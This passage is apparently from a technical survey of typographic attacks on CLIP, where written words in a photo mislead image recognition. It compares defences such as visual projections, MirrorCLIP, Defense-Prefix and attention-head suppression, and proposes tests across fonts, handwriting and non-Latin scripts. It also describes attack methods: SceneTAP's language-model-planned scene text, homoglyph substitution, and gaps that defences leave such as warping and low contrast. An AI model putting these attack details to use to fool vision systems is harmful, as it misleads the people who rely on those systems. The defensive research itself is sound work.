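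These results are sample pictures, with no count of how often the method succeeds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some samples, including one of the apples, still mix the two kinds of content. Imperfect separation matters more in image generation than in classification, because a generator may draw whatever remains of the word, while a small remnant affects classification only if it changes the ranking.

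MirrorCLIP's visual part is the sum of two similar embeddings in most coordinates, so it is nearly twice as long as either. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, but a generator's output may, so it seems sensible to rescale the vector to the length of the original embedding before generating images.

The visual projection is harder to use with such a generator because its output has 256 numbers, while the generator needs a full-length embedding. One would have to map the result back with UUᵀv, and the generator may not work well with a vector that lacks half its usual directions. The projection is easier to use where CLIP only scores pictures against a prompt, as in the VQGAN test, where it nearly eliminated detectable words. Azuma and Matsui also tried Defense-Prefix with VQGAN. Prompts such as "peas" and "corn" produced images with meaningless strings in place of the prompt word,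 so the prefix hides the spelling but doesn't stop the generator from drawing letters.

### Detecting generated images

Huang and colleagues (2024) use the visual projection for a quite different purpose in *ASAP*, a tool that helps people find telltale patterns in AI-generated images. It passes an image through these steps:

1. ViT-B/32 produces an embedding of 512 numbers.
2. The visual projection reduces it to 256.
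3. A trained linear layer, the distiller, reduces these to 16.
4. A final layer combines the 16 numbers into a verdict of real or fake.

For each of the 16 numbers, the tool traces gradients back to the attention in CLIP's last layer and highlights the parts of the picture that influenced it. If vᵢ is one of the numbers and wᵢ its weight in the final layer, its share of the verdict is

cᵢ = vᵢwᵢ / Σⱼ|vⱼwⱼ|,

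with positive values pointing towards fake. Huang and colleagues include the visual projection because they expect information about text to obscure the pixels that matter for authenticity.

This is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how the tool performs without the projection. Steps 2 to 4 are linear up to the final verdict, so together they amount to one set of weights on the original 512 numbers. A linear classifier trained on the full embedding could learn the same weights. The projection therefore can't add information, only prevent the classifier from using certain directions.

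Reducing written words with the projection helps if the classifier would otherwise rely on captions or watermarks that happen to be more common in one group, but it hurts if the lettering is a clue, as garbled text in generated pictures often is. The projection also discards much visual detail, some of which may help to expose fakes. A trained classifier may still use written words, since they remain partly readable in the visual part. The full embedding is the safer starting point for detecting fakes until someone compares it with the visual part.

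### When the text is evidence

In all the recognition tests above, the writing is misleading, but on packaging and signs it is usually right. Two medicine boxes may look alike except for the name, and the word "bakery" on a sign may be the best clue to what a shop sells. A method that removes writing would make CLIP worse at telling such products and shops apart, and the standard scores would not show it.

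Liu and colleagues' conditional version of head suppression doesn't solve this problem. It acts when a reading head responds unusually strongly, as it probably would on a box covered in large print. The strength of the response indicates that text is present, but not whether it is misleading. Blurring has the same weakness.

For such images, a system could compute both parts and compare them. If the visual part matches a medicine box and the written word names a medicine, the system could accept the name. If the visual part matches an apple and the word is "iPod", it could report both or ask a person. MirrorCLIP supplies both parts from the same two passes through the encoder. On the three collections of attack photos, its visual part gives the correct object 68.69% of the time and its textual part gives the correct word 72.51% of the time. If the errors were independent, both would be right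 for only about half of the photos, so a system that compares them would need a lot of human checking. No one appears to have tested this approach on packaging or signs.

| Task | First choice | Reason | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects beside printed text | Blur detected text | Best published scores on attacked ImageNet-100 | Runs a detector on every image and fails if it misses the text |
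| Recognise objects with a large CLIP model, without a text detector | Suppress reading heads | Large gains at around half a point on ordinary images | The model reads much less well |
| Recognise objects with ViT-B/32, without training | MirrorCLIP, visual part | 34.6% → 50.1% on attacked images, with no loss on ordinary ones | Two encoder passes, and little help with words like "noon" |
| Classify stored embeddings | Defense-Prefix | Leaves the image embeddings unchanged | Needs training, and gains vary widely between models |
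| Find a known word in a photograph | Spelling projection, or MirrorCLIP's textual part without training | Both reduce interference from the object | Both choose only from a list |
| Make variations without lettering | MirrorCLIP, visual part | Convincing samples | No success rate |
| Guide a generator with a text prompt | Visual projection | Almost no detectable words | Letter-like texture remains |
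| Detect generated images | Full embedding | No measured benefit from a projection | The classifier may rely on captions or watermarks |
| Recognise packaging, shopfronts and signs | Full embedding, or both parts with a check for disagreement | The text is often the best evidence | The full embedding remains open to attack, and the check is untested |

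## Testing new fonts, handwriting and writing systems

Researchers developed most of these methods with lettering they made themselves, nearly always English words in a few ordinary fonts. Real-world writing can differ from this in its words, typeface, physical setting, and script or language. The evidence is good for new words, fairly good for new typefaces and handwritten notes, and almost nonexistent for other scripts.

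New lettering is mainly a threat if CLIP can read it. When a defended model correctly identifies a mug with an illegible scrawl on it, the defence may have done nothing. A test therefore has to measure how much harm the writing does to the undefended model. If adding words lowers accuracy by E points without the defence and by E′ points with it, the defence removes a share of

1 − E′/E

of their effect. On the validation tuples of Materzyńska and colleagues, added words cost the full embedding 23.68 points and the visual projection 9.75, so the projection removes 59% of the effect.

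### The lettering behind each method

| Method | Words | Lettering |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and visual projections | Lowercase strings of 3 to 10 letters, half of them nonsense | Not described |
| Defense-Prefix | Wrong category names | Roman, Courier or Times, 20 to 40 points on a 224-pixel image, in eight colours with a thin outline |
| *Dyslexify* | Wrong category names | Times New Roman, Georgia or Arial |
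| Text attribution score | Words from a reference list | A strip along one edge that takes up a fifth of the picture |

None of the papers behind these methods describes fitting them to another script.

### New words

The spelling projection scored 91.89% on 20,258 real words that it never saw in training. Its 88.15% on nonsense strings needs a small correction, because some short strings must have appeared in training by chance. If training covered all 1.28 million ImageNet photos and string lengths were evenly spread, it included about 80,000 three-letter strings, enough to cover nearly all of the 17,576 possible ones. It would also have covered about a sixth of the four-letter strings and hardly any longer ones. About one in seven validation strings would then be a repeat. Even if the projection matched every repeat correctly, it would still have matched 86% of the new strings, so it has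 clearly learned something about spelling in general.

Signs and labels also contain capitals, digits, accents and phrases, which the training strings lacked. Capitals may cause the least trouble, because CLIP's text encoder converts its input to lowercase. "EXIT" and "exit" therefore differ only as images.

It is less certain that the projections work on digits. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that how well CLIP reads varies a good deal with the type of text (words or numbers) and with whether the text is digitally rendered or part of a natural image. CLIP is best at rendered text that consists mostly of words. Nobody seems to have tested whether the projections work on prices or dates.

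Lin and colleagues also compared images of two-word phrases with the same phrases as text, and found that the cosine similarity gradually fell as the phrases became very long. They suspect CLIP detects text word by word.

OpenAI's researchers trained a linear classifier on CLIP's vectors for images of written sentences, and it distinguished positive from negative sentences with 80.5% accuracy. The visual projection learned to ignore single words, so it could make every word in a sentence hard to match but still leave the sentence's sentiment detectable. A sentiment classifier trained on the projected vectors would be a useful addition to the leakage tests.

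### Reading photographed words

Materzyńska and colleagues tested the spelling projection on lettering they had not drawn, using IIIT5K, a dataset of cropped photographs of words. In one task the candidate words came from a list of 1,000, and in the other they were all 1,772 different words in the dataset.

| Embedding | 1,000 words | 1,772 words |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 512 dimensions | 69.43% | 63.00% |
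| Spelling projection, 128 dimensions | 67.67% | 63.20% |
| Spelling projection, 64 dimensions | 64.56% | 61.17% |
| 128 dimensions, no orthogonality penalty | 45.56% | 39.23% |
| 64 dimensions, no orthogonality penalty | 44.80% | 39.00% |

With the penalty, the projection keeps most of CLIP's ability to read photographed words, although it learned from rendered ones. It does not improve on CLIP for photographs, though it raised accuracy on rendered word images by more than 15 points. One likely reason is that photographed letters vary in ways that clean rendered ones don't, and the best 64 directions for rendered words leave out some that help with real signs. The better results with 128 dimensions fit this explanation.

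The orthogonality penalty matters more here than on rendered text. Removing it lowers the score on the 1,000-word task with 64 dimensions by 20 points, compared with 10 on word images. Without the penalty, the matrix apparently stretches directions that suit the lettering it was trained on much better than real signs.

IIIT5K scores are hard to compare between papers. Hufe and colleagues report 29.2% for an undefended ViT-B on the dataset's medium list, which in the standard version also has 1,000 words. This is 40 points below the CLIP score in the table. They used an OpenCLIP model, but that is unlikely to explain the gap, since Lin and colleagues found OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 clearly better at spotting text than OpenAI's. The gap may come from the prompts. Materzyńska and colleagues embedded the bare words, and Hufe and colleagues don't give their template.

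### New typefaces and materials

Azuma and Matsui's test of the released visual projection roughly checks how it handles new lettering. They wrote wrong category names on ImageNet photos in their own fonts, sizes and colours. The words lowered CLIP's accuracy by 22.92 points and the projection's by 9.47, so the projection removed 59% of the effect, the same share as on its own validation data. Materzyńska and colleagues don't name their fonts, so some may overlap, but the sizes, colours and choice of words are unlikely to have all matched.

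Fonts may matter little. *Interpreting OCR*, a summary by the research group Precog of work by Vennam and colleagues, reports evidence that CLIP's image vectors contain a subspace that represents the meaning of rendered text regardless of font. If a word produces nearly the same vector in a new font as in an old one, a projection fitted to the old font should also remove the word in the new font. However, this finding concerns meaning, and the projections depend at least as much on spelling.

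Liu and colleagues tested lettering that looks much less like ordinary type. They took 5,000 photos from 100 ImageNet categories and used Qwen-Image-Edit, an image-editing model, to add a wrong category name next to the object. The name appeared in one of seven forms:

- a neon sign
- a comic speech balloon
- a street sign
- a billboard
- an engraved metal plate
- sculpted 3D lettering
- an obvious watermark

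Head suppression with the text attribution score raised average accuracy on the ImageNet-100-Text-D collection from 57.7% to 76.7%. The Clarity Score reached 75.3% and *Dyslexify* 71.4%.

The attribution score selected heads using plain text along the edge of the picture, and the Clarity Score used no added text, so these results show transfer to unfamiliar lettering. The gains with the attribution score are also fairly even across the five models, ranging from 16 to 23 points, compared with 18 to 41 points on the 2022 sticky-note photos.

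Liu and colleagues publish only the average over all seven forms, so a method could do well on billboards and watermarks but fail on neon, and the average could hide it. The editing model also made occasional spelling mistakes, which probably weakened some of the attacks. Readers can't calculate what share of the harm the methods removed, because the clean photos in the paper come from a different dataset that is also called ImageNet-100 but apparently has other categories.

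### Letters that nobody can read

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues may explain why the same attention heads work for neon and engraved metal. They gave each photo a border of the same shape and filled it with real words, scrambled letter shapes, a texture, a solid colour or nothing. Then they ranked the heads separately for each kind of border.

The scrambled shapes gave a ranking of the heads close to the one from real words, and they predicted slightly better how much suppressing each head would help. In ViT-B/16, the correlation with the measured effect was 0.622 for scrambled shapes and 0.569 for real words. In ViT-H/14, it was 0.385 and 0.350. The heads respond to the form of script, so the writing used to find them doesn't need to be meaningful.

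How specific the heads are to script depends on the model. In ViT-H/14, borders without letter shapes predicted the effect poorly, with correlations of 0.175 or less. In ViT-B/16, plain borders worked almost as well as words, so its heads may respond to anything that looks like a caption strip.

If the heads respond to letter shapes in general, changing the wording or font should not get an attack past the defence. Liu and colleagues make a similar claim, but they say their evaluation does not cover handwriting, extreme warping or very low contrast. They understate their coverage of handwriting, since three of their test sets consist of photographs of words on notes or tags, but the other two gaps are real. CLIP can read words that are rotated, curved or blurred, so an attacker has many variations to try.

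### Handwriting and real scenes

The visual projection and head suppression both improved results on the 2022 sticky-note photos, which shows that methods fitted to rendered words carry over at least partly to notes on real objects.

RTA-100, the largest of the three sets, covers a fair range of conditions. Azuma and Matsui wrote the tags in three styles (normal, bold and italic), with four colours of tag and four of pen, and photographed them from 10 centimetres to 2 metres away. They made sure that the whole word was always visible. A label that is partly hidden or folded is therefore still an open case, and nobody has published the results by style or distance. (Liu and colleagues describe RTA-100 as a mixture of real and synthetic images, some of them from older datasets. Its makers write that they took the pictures themselves.)

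The effect of handwriting is hard to isolate in these sets because the objects and category lists also differ from those in the synthetic tests. On average, the visual projection gains 3 points on synthetic words and 17 on real photos. This gap does not show that handwriting is easier to remove, because the synthetic tests include car models and types of aircraft, which the projection recognises badly with or without words on them.

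*SCAM* (2025) allows a much cleaner comparison of handwritten and synthetic words. It contains 1,162 photographs of objects, each beside a note with an unrelated handwritten word. Each photo has three versions: with the handwriting, with the word removed, and with a synthetic word in its place. The object and background stay the same, so a difference between the handwritten and synthetic versions comes from the lettering. In undefended models, the two kinds of word have similar effects, which supports the use of rendered words in research. The version without a word is the baseline for calculating the share removed. No one appears to have published *SCAM* results for the visual projection or MirrorCLIP, which would be one of the easiest gaps to fill.

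*Not What You Asked For* describes SceneTAP, an attack less conspicuous than a sticky note. SceneTAP uses a language model to plan text that suits the scene and to place it where it is most likely to mislead the attacked model while looking natural to people. It also worked in physical environments. The published tests of text removal include little like this. The street signs and billboards in ImageNet-100-Text-D come closest, but nobody chose their words or positions to be as misleading as possible.

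How well a model reads also depends on the images it was trained on. Hufe and colleagues trained linear probes on two medical versions of CLIP, and the probes identified words added to images more accurately in the X-ray model than in the skin-lesion model. They suggest that the X-ray model learned from the "R" markers that often appear on X-rays. Someone who adapts CLIP to a new field should therefore test its reading again. Hufe and colleagues selected a new set of heads for the skin-lesion model, so their success with it does not show that the original selection would have transferred.

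### A perfect score that was a warning

The linear classifier that Hufe and colleagues trained to detect added words missed the real writing in many photographs, even though it had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random photo with an added word gets a higher score than a random photo without one. A much cruder signal, the amount of attention from a single head in ViT-B to the image patches, had a ROC-AUC of 0.887.

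The perfect score should itself have raised suspicion. Some of the ordinary photos contain watermarks or copyright tags, and a genuine text detector would give those high scores too, which counts against it in this test. Suppose a share p of the ordinary photos contain text, and the detector treats them exactly like photos with added words. Its ROC-AUC is then

(1 − p) · 1 + p · ½ = 1 − p/2.

Even a flawless text detector would score only 0.887 if 23% of the ordinary photos contained text. The true share is unknown, so the attention signal may detect text better than its score indicates.

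Holding out some of the words or photos isn't enough to test a probe that checks the split between written words and visual objects if the same software adds all the lettering. Some of the test images should contain writing that was already there when someone took the picture, and a person should check their labels.

### Other languages and other scripts

The spelling projection handles random strings well, so a foreign word in Latin letters, such as "Apfel", should be no harder for it than "vfnpcd". Its performance on words with accents is less certain.

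No one appears to have published a test of text removal on Chinese, Arabic, Cyrillic or any other non-Latin script, using either CLIP or a multilingual version of it.

Materzyńska and colleagues saw a texture resembling Asian scripts in pictures made with the visual projection, which is the closest thing to evidence about other writing systems. The projection may suppress the shapes of Latin letters but keep the general look of writing, in which case it might do little to reduce the influence of a Chinese label. But the resemblance is an impression from sample pictures, and the texture may not have closely matched any actual script.

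A model may not be able to read a given script at all. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) tested text-recognition models on a wide range of scripts and found that when they failed, they usually produced text in a different script. On average, this happened 68.4% of the time, while they returned nothing 6.0% of the time. The wrong script was often Latin, Arabic or Devanagari, or a close relative of the right one, such as Greek for Coptic. CLIP is a different kind of model, but it always picks an answer from the list it is given, so a test should look at which wrong answers it picks.

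Cyrillic complicates testing because many of its letters look just like Latin ones. In most fonts, the Russian word "сор" (litter) is indistinguishable from the English "cop". *MIXAR* (2026) compares language models that process text as pictures with models that process character codes. Replacing every possible letter of an English prompt with a Unicode lookalike changed almost all the character codes but hardly changed the picture. With about one letter in ten replaced, the picture-based models kept 54% to 83% of their accuracy, while the models that process character codes kept 26% to 56%.

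CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and either could make a test of Cyrillic reading misleading. CLIP might match a picture of "сор" to the English word "cop" because the letters look the same, which could be mistaken for an ability to read Cyrillic. It might also fail to match the picture to the Russian string because of the text encoder alone. To avoid the first problem, test words should contain letters with no Latin lookalike, such as "ж", "щ" and "я".

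Arabic runs from right to left, and most of its letters join up and change shape with their position in the word. Simple drawing software may leave the letters unjoined and put them in the wrong order, producing text that Arabic readers wouldn't recognise. *CLIPPO* (2022), which describes a model that handles both images and text as pixels, mentions left-to-right rendering of Arabic as a problem. Someone who reads Arabic should check the test images.

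Chinese has thousands of characters, each made of components arranged in a particular layout. *Chinese Text Recognition with A Pre-Trained CLIP-Like Model Through Image-IDS Aligning* (2023) describes a model trained to match pictures of characters to descriptions of their components and layout. The model can identify characters that were missing from its training data, and it scored 28 percentage points higher on average than an earlier method on that task. This suggests that a character's components can play much the same role as a word's letters, but ordinary CLIP has had no such training. The spelling projection worked best with 64 dimensions for Latin strings, and the best number for Chinese would need a separate search.

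Mirroring is also a problem, because MirrorCLIP depends on writing looking different when flipped, and common characters such as 山 (mountain) and 木 (tree) look almost the same.

### A test for a new script

*Chinese CLIP* (2022) would be a natural model to start with. Its makers trained it on Chinese image–text pairs and evaluated it on standard image collections with category names translated into Chinese. For this or any other script, a test could go as follows:

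1. Collect photographs of objects without visible text, and have a reader of the script check the category names. Draw the names in several fonts, and keep some of the fonts for testing only.
2. Match pictures of words to typed strings, using both real words and nonsense. For Chinese, the nonsense could include invented characters built from real components.
3. Match pictures of words in one font to pictures of the same words in another. This needs no text encoder. Run it on an untrained network as well, to see how much of the score comes from similar pixels.
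4. Write wrong category names on the photographs, and make copies with a scrambled patch of the same size. The difference in accuracy between the two is E.
5. Apply three versions of the defence, one fitted to Latin letters, one to the new script and one to both, and calculate 1 − E′/E for each.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with Latin words on the same photographs, and with randomly chosen heads or subspaces of the same size.

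If step 2 fails and step 3 succeeds, the image encoder can tell the words apart and the problem lies in the text encoder or in the link between the two. If both fail, the model probably can't read the script, so a defence has little to remove.

The same applies if E is close to zero. With 1,000 photographs, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. An E of 3 points would be too uncertain to divide by, and a defence could appear by chance to remove all or none of the effect.

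Comparing the three versions in step 5 would show what a method has learned to remove. If the version fitted to Latin letters works nearly as well on Chinese as the version fitted to Chinese, it removes writing in general. If it fails where the Chinese version succeeds, it has learned only the shapes of the Latin alphabet. Of the two main approaches, head suppression seems more likely to pass this test, because unreadable shapes were enough to find the right heads, while the projections were trained to match Latin strings to their spelling.
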